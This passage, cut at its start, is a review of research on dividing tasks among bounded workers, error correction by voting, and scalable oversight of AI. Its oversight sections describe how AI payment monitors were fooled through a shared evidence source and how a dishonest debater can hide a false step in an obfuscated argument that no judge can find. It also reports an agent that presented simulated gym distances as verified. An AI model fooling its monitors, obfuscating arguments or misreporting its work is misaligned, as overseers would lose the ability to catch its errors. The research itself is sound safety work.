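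Workers who decide how to check the material before anyone has looked at it can also miss problems they had no reason to expect. A good checklist for clinical trials includes checking the registration, because changes of outcome are a known problem, but it probably wouldn't include checking whether a hospital had recorded some distances in feet. Workers have to return to the question of method after the first answers arrive to deal with surprises like that.

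### Fixed stages and plans made by workers

CrowdForge, a system from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, let workers choose the pieces of a task but kept the order of the stages fixed. The researchers used it in 2011 to produce short encyclopaedia articles about New York City. For each article, one worker on Mechanical Turk wrote an outline, with about five headings on average. Other workers each contributed one fact under one heading, and someone else turned the facts for that heading into a paragraph. The software combined the paragraphs. An average article took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26.

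Readers recruited from the same platform gave the five articles an average of 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for eight articles by individual workers who received about the same total pay. So dividing the work didn't ruin the result, even though there was no way to return to an earlier stage. The outline was the weak point because only one person wrote it. One of the five articles had a bad outline, which damaged every later stage.

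To address this, the researchers improved the outline before anyone used it. They asked 20 workers for outlines of an article about an oil spill, then had workers merge them in groups of three. In direct comparisons, other workers preferred the merged outlines 61% of the time. Merging makes a poor start less likely, but it can't correct an outline whose flaws appear only when somebody starts collecting facts.

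On a harder task, the researchers did change the division after seeing how it worked. They wanted the crowd to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper article, and first gave workers the whole paper and asked for the one finding a general reader most needed to know. This was too much for the workers, so after several attempts the researchers gave them only the abstract, with an example of how a journalist had turned another abstract into an opening. A journalist who looked at the first ten openings found the paper's main point in seven of them. The workers' difficulties revealed the problem, but the researchers, who could see the whole design, fixed it.

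Turkomatic gave workers more control over the plan. A worker could solve a task or divide it into smaller tasks for others. The customer could watch the plan develop, change tasks and answers, and ask for new solutions. Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful, but the work was substantially better when the customer intervened. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) offer a likely reason in *Flash Organizations*, where they discuss earlier crowd-work systems. Workers don't always have enough context to write sensible new steps, so their changes can be inconsistent or illogical.

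Giving a bounded worker permission to change the plan may achieve little by itself. The worker assigned walking distance knew something the plan's author didn't, but she knew nothing about the other answers or the rule for combining them.

### Letting workers propose changes

Skilled workers have trouble with fixed plans too. Valentine and colleagues first tried giving expert freelancers a predetermined sequence of tasks. The teams kept failing at complex, open-ended goals because nobody could fully divide the work in advance.

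*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examined how such workflows constrain complex work. *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (1Cademy, 2021), a short set of study notes, gives two of its findings. Workers who had found a better option couldn't switch to it, and the division into individual steps encouraged them to focus on their own step and lose sight of the final product. The second effect may be harder to fix, since a worker who thinks only about her own step won't look for a better option.

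1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists some remedies the researchers proposed. Workers could use a panic button to report that the task design needed to change. They could also inspect work from an earlier stage and send it back. Project managers could respond to these reports, and workers could learn the workflow's structure and the assumptions behind it.

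The button would suit a bounded worker because pressing it takes almost no time and sends a single bit, but she couldn't use it to explain what she had found. In the trial example, a project manager would have to open the page on walking and work out why a change of main outcome mattered, which takes a wider view than any worker in the tree has. Explaining the workflow to everyone also has a drawback, because each worker then has more to read before she can start.

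After their early failures, Valentine and colleagues built a system in which any member could propose a change by editing a copy of the current plan and sending it to the person one level above them, who accepted or rejected it. They tried the system on three projects: an app for ambulance crews, a card game and a web portal for planning workshops. In all, 93 freelancers worked 3,261 hours. Each project reached its goal within six weeks, and expert reviewers rated the results acceptable.

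The plans went through 566 changes during the work. Users who tried an early version of the ambulance app showed that it needed a redesign for severe injuries, so the team leads proposed 15 more tasks. For the card game, 12 poets wrote short poems for the cards, and the leaders realised only afterwards that they wanted a consistent tone. Reading any one poem wouldn't have revealed the problem. The leaders hired another poet to go over the poems and make them fit together.

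Ordinary team members proposed relatively few of these changes. Valentine and colleagues write that ordinary members accounted for 22.4% and project leaders for 9.4%, but their breakdown by project implies the opposite, so they probably swapped the two figures. By that breakdown, ordinary members made 53 of the 566 changes, and none of the 335 in the ambulance project, though the paper describes a marketer on that project who proposed four and may have been counted as a team lead. Team leads, who had a wider view but were still close to the work, made 68.2%.

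The study shows that projects can succeed with a plan that keeps changing. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the changes helped. Some workers wished that the leaders had planned more carefully and made fewer changes. The freelancers were also far from bounded, since their median task lasted about three hours and they could see a timeline of the whole project and discuss changes with one another.

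In a tree of questions, the person one level up usually also has only a few minutes and a narrow view. News that affects the root question may have to pass through several such people. If each passes it on with a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure), it gets through four levels only about 41% of the time.

### Notes for the next worker

A change of plan helps only if the next person to open the page learns about it. The programmers in Ought's relay had to pass on their plans each turn. One participant remembered at first pushing the problem as far as possible and leaving haphazard notes. Over time, the group developed shared strategies and a shorthand.

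The participant drew two lessons from watching the relay. The first was that players needed a simple way to hide details, so that the next person would see only what she needed. The second was that anyone creating a subtask should first decide what it must return to the person who asked for it, because this simplifies the work and makes the pieces easier to combine. These are one person's impressions, and the players solved too few problems to test them.

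The second lesson would have helped in the arthritis trial. If the first worker had required every reply to give the size of the effect, its uncertainty, and the outcome's place in the original registration, the worker on walking would have reported the change as part of an ordinary answer. That would have required the first worker to think of the registration beforehand. A blank space for "anything that might change the plan" needs less foresight, but whoever combines the answers has to read whatever people write there.

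Once the plan has changed, a note on the root page could be quite short:

- **Changed:** walking distance was the planned main outcome.
- **Keep:** the figures for pain, walking and side effects.
- **Next:** find out when and why the researchers switched outcomes.
- **Don't use:** the earlier rule for combining the answers.

With these labels, the next worker doesn't have to reread three finished pages to find out what state the work is in. To follow a "keep" label, she also has to trust a stranger's judgement, as relay players had to trust one another's code. If the worker who wrote "keep" was wrong about the figures, the label would make the mistake harder to notice.

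### Repairing a division between runs

Improving a division by trial and error is easier with a language model than with a crowd, because a model can redo the divided task many times at little cost, while a crowd has to do its work again whenever the plan changes. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes Ought's version of this method, developed when language models were much weaker. The team wrote programs that split questions about research papers into separate calls to a model.

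A person then used a tool that displayed the steps of each run to find the failing parts of a program. She might divide a failing part further, give it more context or have the model reason step by step, while leaving the rest alone. The table compares the resulting programs with simpler ones that divided the work less, using test questions that had not been used in development.

| Task | Simpler program | After revision |
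|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a randomised trial | 25% | 65% |
| Evaluating whether participants followed a medical treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but they can't all be credited to better division, because the revisions also added context and step-by-step reasoning. A current model might answer many of these questions without any division.

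Unlike a bounded worker, the person could follow an entire run from the question to the final answer and find the step that had gone wrong. She could also reuse her repair on many later papers, while a worker in a question tree may be answering a question that nobody will ask again.

Accuracy scores also require known answers. If nobody can answer a question, a developer may not realise that a run has failed, let alone know which step caused the failure. She could develop the program on similar questions with known answers and hope the repairs carry over. Reppert and colleagues hoped that automating the process would keep AI systems interpretable and safe on increasingly complex tasks, but the automated process would still need a way to recognise failures.

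*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, connects this kind of work with the earlier crowd systems. It lists user guidance and adaptable structures among the strategies for encouraging creative results. That fits what happened to the freelancers, whose fixed plans failed on open-ended goals.

### People who edit an AI agent's plan

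Ordinary users can also revise an AI's division of a task. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out. The researchers studied what happened when people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

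People could repair flawed plans and correct errors while the agent was working, and this sometimes improved the results. In some tasks, however, their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions. It did not teach them when to trust the outcome. This may be because a plausible plan can persuade people to trust an agent that is wrong, according to He and colleagues, who recommend adapting the user's role to the task and the person.

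Agents have improved a good deal since then, so their plans probably contain fewer obvious mistakes, and users' changes may now help less on average.

These participants could see the whole plan, and most people know roughly what booking a flight involves. A bounded worker who has to approve a change to a question tree may have neither advantage. The participants also reviewed the plan before the agent had carried out any of it, so they had no early results to judge it by. A person reviewing the arthritis plan at that stage would probably have approved it, because dividing a trial by outcome seems reasonable before anyone has opened the registration.

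## How errors reach the final answer and how far they can be corrected

Even a well-chosen plan depends on people who sometimes get their own piece wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, every step must be right, and a worker gets each one right with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, so that an error on one step makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the whole task comes out right with probability

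pⁿ.

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the chance that every step is right is about 37%. The chain fails more often than it succeeds, even though a worker with 99% accuracy would look excellent on any test of single steps.

One remedy is to give each step to three people and accept the majority's answer. A step then fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 97%. The third person is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on about 2% of steps, so the whole task takes about 202 answers on average instead of 300.

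### Mistakes that everyone makes

The calculation assumes that the three people make different mistakes. But some steps may mislead everyone, as the quotes about "kids" and "brats" in Ought's claim tree about activists probably would. Asking more workers doesn't remove these shared mistakes, which are called correlated errors.

Suppose 0.5% of steps mislead every worker, and each worker also makes independent mistakes that bring their total error rate to 1%. The chance that none of 100 steps is misleading is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and voting can't raise the chance of a correct final answer above that. Three voters per step bring it to about 60%, and a thousand would add less than one percentage point.

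Voting can also increase the error rate. If 60% of workers get a step wrong in the same way, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that several of them shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best equally safe vote-counting rule. People who all read the same 200 characters of a film review also share a source of evidence. A second judge who reads a different part of the review may be more useful than ten who read the same quote, though someone then has to choose the other part.

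### What a single veto costs

By the same arithmetic, the weakest-link rule rejects many sound arguments. If an argument has four valid steps and judges wrongly reject a valid step 10% of the time, the rule accepts the argument with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and rejects it about 34% of the time.

Extra judges can help or hurt, depending on how their verdicts are combined. The table assumes independent judges who also miss an invalid step 30% of the time. The error rates are invented. Each unsound argument has one invalid step and three valid ones.

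| Who decides on each step | Sound arguments rejected | Unsound arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 34% | 22% |
| Majority of three judges | 11% | 20% |
| Three judges, any of whom can reject | 72% | 1% |

Ought's best setting for its deepest trees worked much like the rule in the last row, which may be one reason it rejected so many true claims. The 1% in that row also depends on the judges making their errors independently. If an invalid step fools either all three judges or none of them, the rule accepts 12% of unsound arguments. That is still lower than the rate for a single judge, but only because the extra judges wrongly reject more of the argument's valid steps.

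### When a tree absorbs a mistake

In many tasks, the final answer can be right even if some of the pieces are wrong, depending on what the worker above does with each reply.

If someone adds up ten costs of similar size, overestimating one by 50% raises the total by only about 5%. If she compares two transit designs that cost 3 billion and 5 billion, a 20% error in either figure doesn't change which one is cheaper. When figures are multiplied, an error in one changes the answer by the same proportion, so doubling the number of trips in the estimate of time spent waiting for buses doubles the result. A worker who merges summaries may copy a wrong name, which then passes unchanged up the tree of summaries.

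A rough formula shows how much this matters. Let e be the chance that a worker makes a mistake of her own, b the number of subquestions she asks, and a the chance that one wrong reply makes her answer wrong. If answers at one level are wrong with probability x, answers at the level above are wrong with probability of about

e + abx.

As the tree gets taller, the error rate levels off at e / (1 − ab) if ab is below 1. If ab is above 1, the error rate grows with each level until the approximation is no longer accurate.

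In a tree with four levels, three subquestions per page and a 1% chance of a mistake on each of its 40 pages, the root answer is wrong 33% of the time if every mistake goes all the way up (a = 1). If only one wrong reply in five spoils the answer above it (a = 0.2), the root is wrong about 2% of the time, and adding more levels never takes this above 2.5%. Nobody has measured how often wrong replies spoil the answers above them in a real question tree, but the rate is probably high when each worker asks only for facts she can't check herself.

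In a tree, each answer also has only one route to the top. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into messages between AI agents. Agents in a flat network still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could arrive by another path, while those in chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem.

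### Christiano's vote among three agents

Amplification can multiply errors from one round of training to the next. Suppose H asks ten copies of X for help, each copy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and one bad answer is enough to spoil her own. She then fails nearly 10% of the time. If the next X learns to imitate her, including her failures, and she consults ten copies of it, she fails about 63% of the time.

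In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a procedure to bring the failure rate back down. He assumed that each agent has a small probability ε of working against the group's purpose, whatever question it receives. Three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

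With ε = 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad about 3ε², or 0.03%, of the time, and exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good agents couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the group would pick the bad one in a third of the cases with one bad agent and fail 1% of the time, as often as a single agent. So the group does better than a single agent only if good agents recognise each other's proposals more often than chance. If they were fooled in only one in ten of these cases, the group would fail about 0.33% of the time.

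Alternating between delegation and voting could make the system both more able and more reliable, provided that failures are rare enough to begin with. Suppose delegation multiplies the failure rate by ten and a perfect vote then reduces a rate of ε to 3ε². The overall rate falls only if 3(10ε)² is less than ε, so ε must start below 1 in 300. Christiano thought a favourable balance was plausible but far from certain.

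Ordinary computers get reliable results by doing a calculation three times and taking the majority. Christiano saw several reasons why this is harder with agents who deliberate. There may be many good answers, so good agents may rarely agree. If each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, the failure rate stays at 1% unless the agents can recognise good answers other than their own. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others may also talk them into something harmful. Criticising one another's proposals also takes time away from the question, which is a serious problem for a worker who has only ten minutes.

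In a task with several decisions, three good agents may each propose a first move that belongs to a different plan. Once the group chooses a move, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue, so the other two can't correct its later mistakes. The agents would need a plan that all three understand, much as the players in Ought's relay needed notes that a stranger could use.

The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a later method for combining several AI models, with safety guarantees if more than half of the models are good. The guarantees also depend on how much the good models' likely answers overlap, which is another form of the problem of the 99 good answers. The talk leaves open how to obtain the good models.

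Christiano assumes that failure has nothing to do with the question. This assumption is important, and it may not hold for bounded workers. A bounded worker is usually well-meaning and goes wrong because a particular page is confusing or lacks context, so her two colleagues may well go wrong on it too.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well voting can correct errors when conditions are good. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575.

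Language models working through the puzzle alone had usually managed five or six disks but almost always failed with more. MAKER divided the task as finely as possible, making a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small and cheap model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins with probability

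pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance. GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three, and their run finished without a wrong move.

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of one more vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of s, the number of steps, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

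Larger pieces quickly become expensive, because MAKER counts two answers as votes for the same thing only if they match exactly. If each call handles m steps and p is the chance of getting one step right, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, apart from a small saving in the number of votes. With p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for pieces of 100 steps and about 23,000 for pieces of 1,000. Santos found a weaker case for tiny pieces with invoices, where handovers caused errors and nobody voted on the steps.

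MAKER also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Such answers were too rare to affect average accuracy much, and discarding them mattered more because they tended to occur on the same steps. When the software accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

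Some correlation remained, and one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, even one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin the result.

### What people would need to do the same

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and defined a step as one move, so MAKER didn't have to work out how to divide the task. The result is impressive evidence that cheap, unreliable models can carry out an algorithm, but not that they can find one. The researchers are clear that they tested execution, not insight.

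Every position also had exactly one right move under the strategy, so software could count votes by comparing text. Two good judges of a film review might word the same answer differently, or they might disagree about what the claim means, as Ought's judges seem to have done. Someone would have to decide which answers agree before counting the votes.

The researchers could also measure p before they started, because they knew the right move for every position. In oversight, p is often unknown for the steps where people most need to know it. People might score much better on a test of easier questions with known answers than they would on the real task.

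People are also slow. At one minute per vote and three votes per move, the puzzle would take about 29 years of full-time work. People could vote on the same move simultaneously, but each move depends on the position left by the previous one, so even an unlimited number of people working day and night would need two years.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the system to tasks without a known division. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication has one right answer at every step, so the results are weak evidence about whether people could choose a good plan for a fuzzy task by voting.

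### Where to put a few checks

If people can't vote on every step, they may still be able to review an AI's work at a few points. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, asked where to place these reviews. In their setup, an AI produces a document in T stages, and a person who knows what she wants can review it K times. They concluded that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on, which usually means checking more often near the start.

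In the model, the AI's expected error grows with each stage since the last review. A review cuts the errors in the new material to a fixed fraction κ of their former size, and the AI then starts afresh with a better estimate of what the person wants. The person rereads the entire draft each time, so later reviews take more work.

For ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and a moderate penalty for reading, the best schedule puts reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Its total penalty is 11.0 in the model's units, of which 5.6 comes from reading. The total is 12.0 with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, and 16.6 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. If the penalty for reading rises very steeply, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

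Reviews cluster early only because later ones require more reading. If every review takes the same effort, the gaps before them are equal or differ by at most one stage. A bounded worker who reads only the newest piece puts roughly the same effort into each review, so the theorem gives no reason for that worker to check more often early on.

Luo and Ding tried six schedules on two tasks: writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers and building ten web pages. An AI did both tasks, and language models rather than people acted as the reviewer and the judge.

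| Reviews after stages | Related work: tokens read by reviewer | Related work: quality, 1 to 10 | Web page: quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Any reviewing was much better than none. For the related-work sections, the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, so timing made no clear difference to quality. Early reviews required less reading, but that is almost guaranteed when early drafts are shorter. Timing seems to have mattered more for the web pages, where waiting until stage 7 to review did worse than most other schedules.

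The results that Luo and Ding regard as support for their principle are a weak test of it. Four of the five schedules with reviews have gaps that never shrink, including the one they call uniform, whose gaps are 2, 3 and 3. In the fifth, the AI also worked alone for seven stages before the first review, which could explain the schedule's low score on the web pages without the theorem.

### Early mistakes in long runs

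The model leaves out a simpler reason to check early, which is that a mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. In the model, a mistake that survives a review does no further damage.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions. They had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the runs where they could measure the timing, the mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

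Wang and colleagues give an example from an earlier study, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. A quick check just after the renaming could have caught the mistake, but a check at the end would have found only an agent waiting.

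In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents often responded to problems by making a new plan, but none of their responses fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

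These figures understate how often agents correct mistakes, because the sample leaves out every run in which agents corrected a mistake and went on to succeed. Wang and colleagues also did not have people check Claude's annotations. In the 88 runs where people had marked a decisive mistake, Claude placed the mistake within one step of the marked step 59% of the time, but placed it earlier than the marked step in 37 runs.

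Some failures had nothing to do with any worker's answer. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This count comes from a simple text search and doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Voting on the agents' answers could not have prevented these failures, because the fault was in the software that delivered the final answer.

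Wang and colleagues also give a small model of why it helps to correct mistakes after they happen. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never removed, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a long task doesn't need near-perfect workers if someone notices and corrects mistakes before they become irreversible.

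### What review costs

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes choosing the cheapest way of using human reviewers that meets a set reliability target. Wang and colleagues quote its comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second may have needed less review because it gave better signs of which answers were wrong.

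*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. A decision costs more if it goes to a person than if the AI makes it alone, but each uncaught error by the AI adds a penalty. Suppose that sending a decision to a person costs $2 more and an uncaught error costs $100 (invented figures). A person should look at any decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

The formula includes no penalty for errors on decisions that go to a person, which amounts to assuming the person is always right. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of faults specific to that program. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, the same $2 check is worth making only when the chance of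 an error is above 4%.

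## Flaws that no single step reveals

Reviewers can correct a wrong step only if they look at it, and they can't look at every step of a long argument. In debate, the opposing side is supposed to solve this by showing the judge where the error is, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that it often can't.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of attentive judges who had each got at least one easy physics question wrong. A debater with a wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error neither she nor her opponent could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The opponent may know the conclusion is false because she worked out the right answer another way, but still not know which step is wrong.

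Factoring large numbers is a mathematical example. A computer can quickly show that a number with 617 digits isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since the opponent could explain to the judge that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found no similar explanation that would expose the false arguments in the physics debates.

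### One false claim among 1,024

A simplified version of a method they describe shows how such an argument can grow. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a bridge will hold a heavy truck (the bridge is invented). Someone has tossed a coin inside a sealed box, and neither debater knows how it landed. The debater makes two claims:

1. The coin landed heads.
2. If the coin landed heads, the bridge will hold.

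Together they imply that the bridge will hold. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin landed heads, claim 2 is false, and if tails, claim 1 is false. Exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

The debater can then defend each claim with two more claims that involve a new coin. She chooses them so that a true claim gets two true supporting claims, and a false one gets one true and one false. After two rounds there are four claims, and after ten there are 1,024, but only one is false. The opponent knows that the bridge will collapse, but she can only say that any given claim has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

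A judge would reject irrelevant evidence, so in a real debate, the debater looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. They built or studied these arguments themselves, so other physicists might have found some of the flaws.

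### Why checking a random step rarely helps

Suppose the judge can check any claim in the bridge argument by opening the boxes it mentions. If she checks one at random, she has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. With 100 checks, her chance is about 10%, and she needs 512 checks for a 50% chance.

She learns very little from finding no error. If she starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound rather than obfuscated, 100 checks that find no error raise her confidence to only about 53%.

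The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest physics arguments in which less than half of the tree already had about 30 claims. A dishonest opponent can also insist that a sound argument must have a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent does with an obfuscated one, so the judge hears the same dispute in both cases.

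Checking every claim does not solve the problem either, because even careful judges would wrongly reject some claims in a long, sound argument. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win on single claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Researchers studying debate had hoped that a judge could trust an enormous argument after debaters showed her a small part of it. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They expect amplification to have the same problem. If it does, a tree of bounded workers could reach a false answer even though nearly every worker answered her own question correctly.

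### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to write out the whole argument instead of leading the judge down through it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes doubly-efficient debate, in which one AI writes down every step. The other reads them all and names one it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument.

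In an example from the paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. One AI reviews the published studies and leaves one out, predicting that three quarters of people would say its methods are clearly flawed. The other AI disputes this step. Human raters then look at that study, without having to read the rest of the review. The first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

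The theorems behind this method assume that people could, with enough time, check the complete written argument, and that both AIs can predict how people would judge any step. An opponent with this ability could find the false claim about the bridge, though slowly, by going through all 1,024 claims. The method doesn't help when an AI knows something for reasons it can't write out in steps people could check.

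The theorems also take human judgement as the standard of correctness. The simplest version requires people to give the same answer every time. Another version allows their answers to vary at random, as long as small changes in the probability of each answer have only a small effect on the result. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number.

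The required number of human judgements grows with K². For a chain in which every step must hold, K can be about as large as the number of steps, and the saving disappears. A "constant" number of judgements can still be enormous. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though the researchers chose them to make the proof work and didn't tune them for practice.

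They also had a computer check a version of this proof with different constants. The check makes a mathematical error less likely, but it doesn't test whether people behave as the theorem requires. The paper leaves open what happens when people consistently get certain questions wrong. If missing context misleads nearly everyone about a step, as it did in some of Ought's claim trees, the protocol will count the popular answer as correct.

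### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Writing everything out also gives up much of debate's efficiency. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that again divides a claim step by step but no longer requires the opponent to know which step is wrong.

1. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
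3. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and may say that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors are worth more. Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, the next error is at most about one point, so hiding the flaw earns the prover very little.

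A correct argument must be stable to win. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subanswer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the answer that depends on them changes with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies do. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random two of the eight are wrong each time, each study is wrong 25% of the time and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead needed all eight studies to be right, one wrong study would be enough to make it fail, so each would have to be wrong only 12.5% of the time and ρ would be 8.

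Stability also determines how much training the method needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. If every claim depends on two others that must both be true, ρ is 2, and ten rounds require about 1,024 debates, which is no better than choosing steps at random. The method helps when a conclusion has more support than it needs, as the drug claim does, but not when the conclusion depends on every step in a long chain. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

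The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the theorem's bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims in each division. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The paper treats g as a small constant, so the method suits trees that divide each claim into only a few subclaims.

A false argument should lose on average even if it is unstable, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. A true claim will also lose if the prover can support it only with an unstable argument or can't answer the subclaims itself. The guarantee covers only average rewards in training, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. It also assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they haven't solved.

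In a revision dated July 2026, they say an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Three of them found and corrected the mistake. The figures above come from the corrected version. They think the main question for experiments is how to use these ideas when training real language models.

### Spot checks when many answers can be wrong

Debate also relies on one of the two AIs being truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says this assumption may be unrealistic, as may the assumption that both AIs are equally able. It proposes methods that use a single AI, which nobody has to trust. The AI states the human answers that its result supposedly depends on and proves that the result follows from them. The checker asks people about a small random sample of those answers.

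Random checking works if a few wrong answers can't change the result. If at least 5% of the answers would have to be wrong to change it, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one when the result has been changed. If one wrong answer could change the result, the checker may have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can handle every such case efficiently.

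They argue that results based on human judgement should hold despite a few mistakes, because people make them. If a result isn't robust enough, they suggest rephrasing questions or taking majority votes, though voting won't remove mistakes that people share.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this approach more efficient by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, so its answer to one question can't depend on which others the checker has asked. They tested the method on computations that used up to 67 million judgements. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, with roughly a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result.

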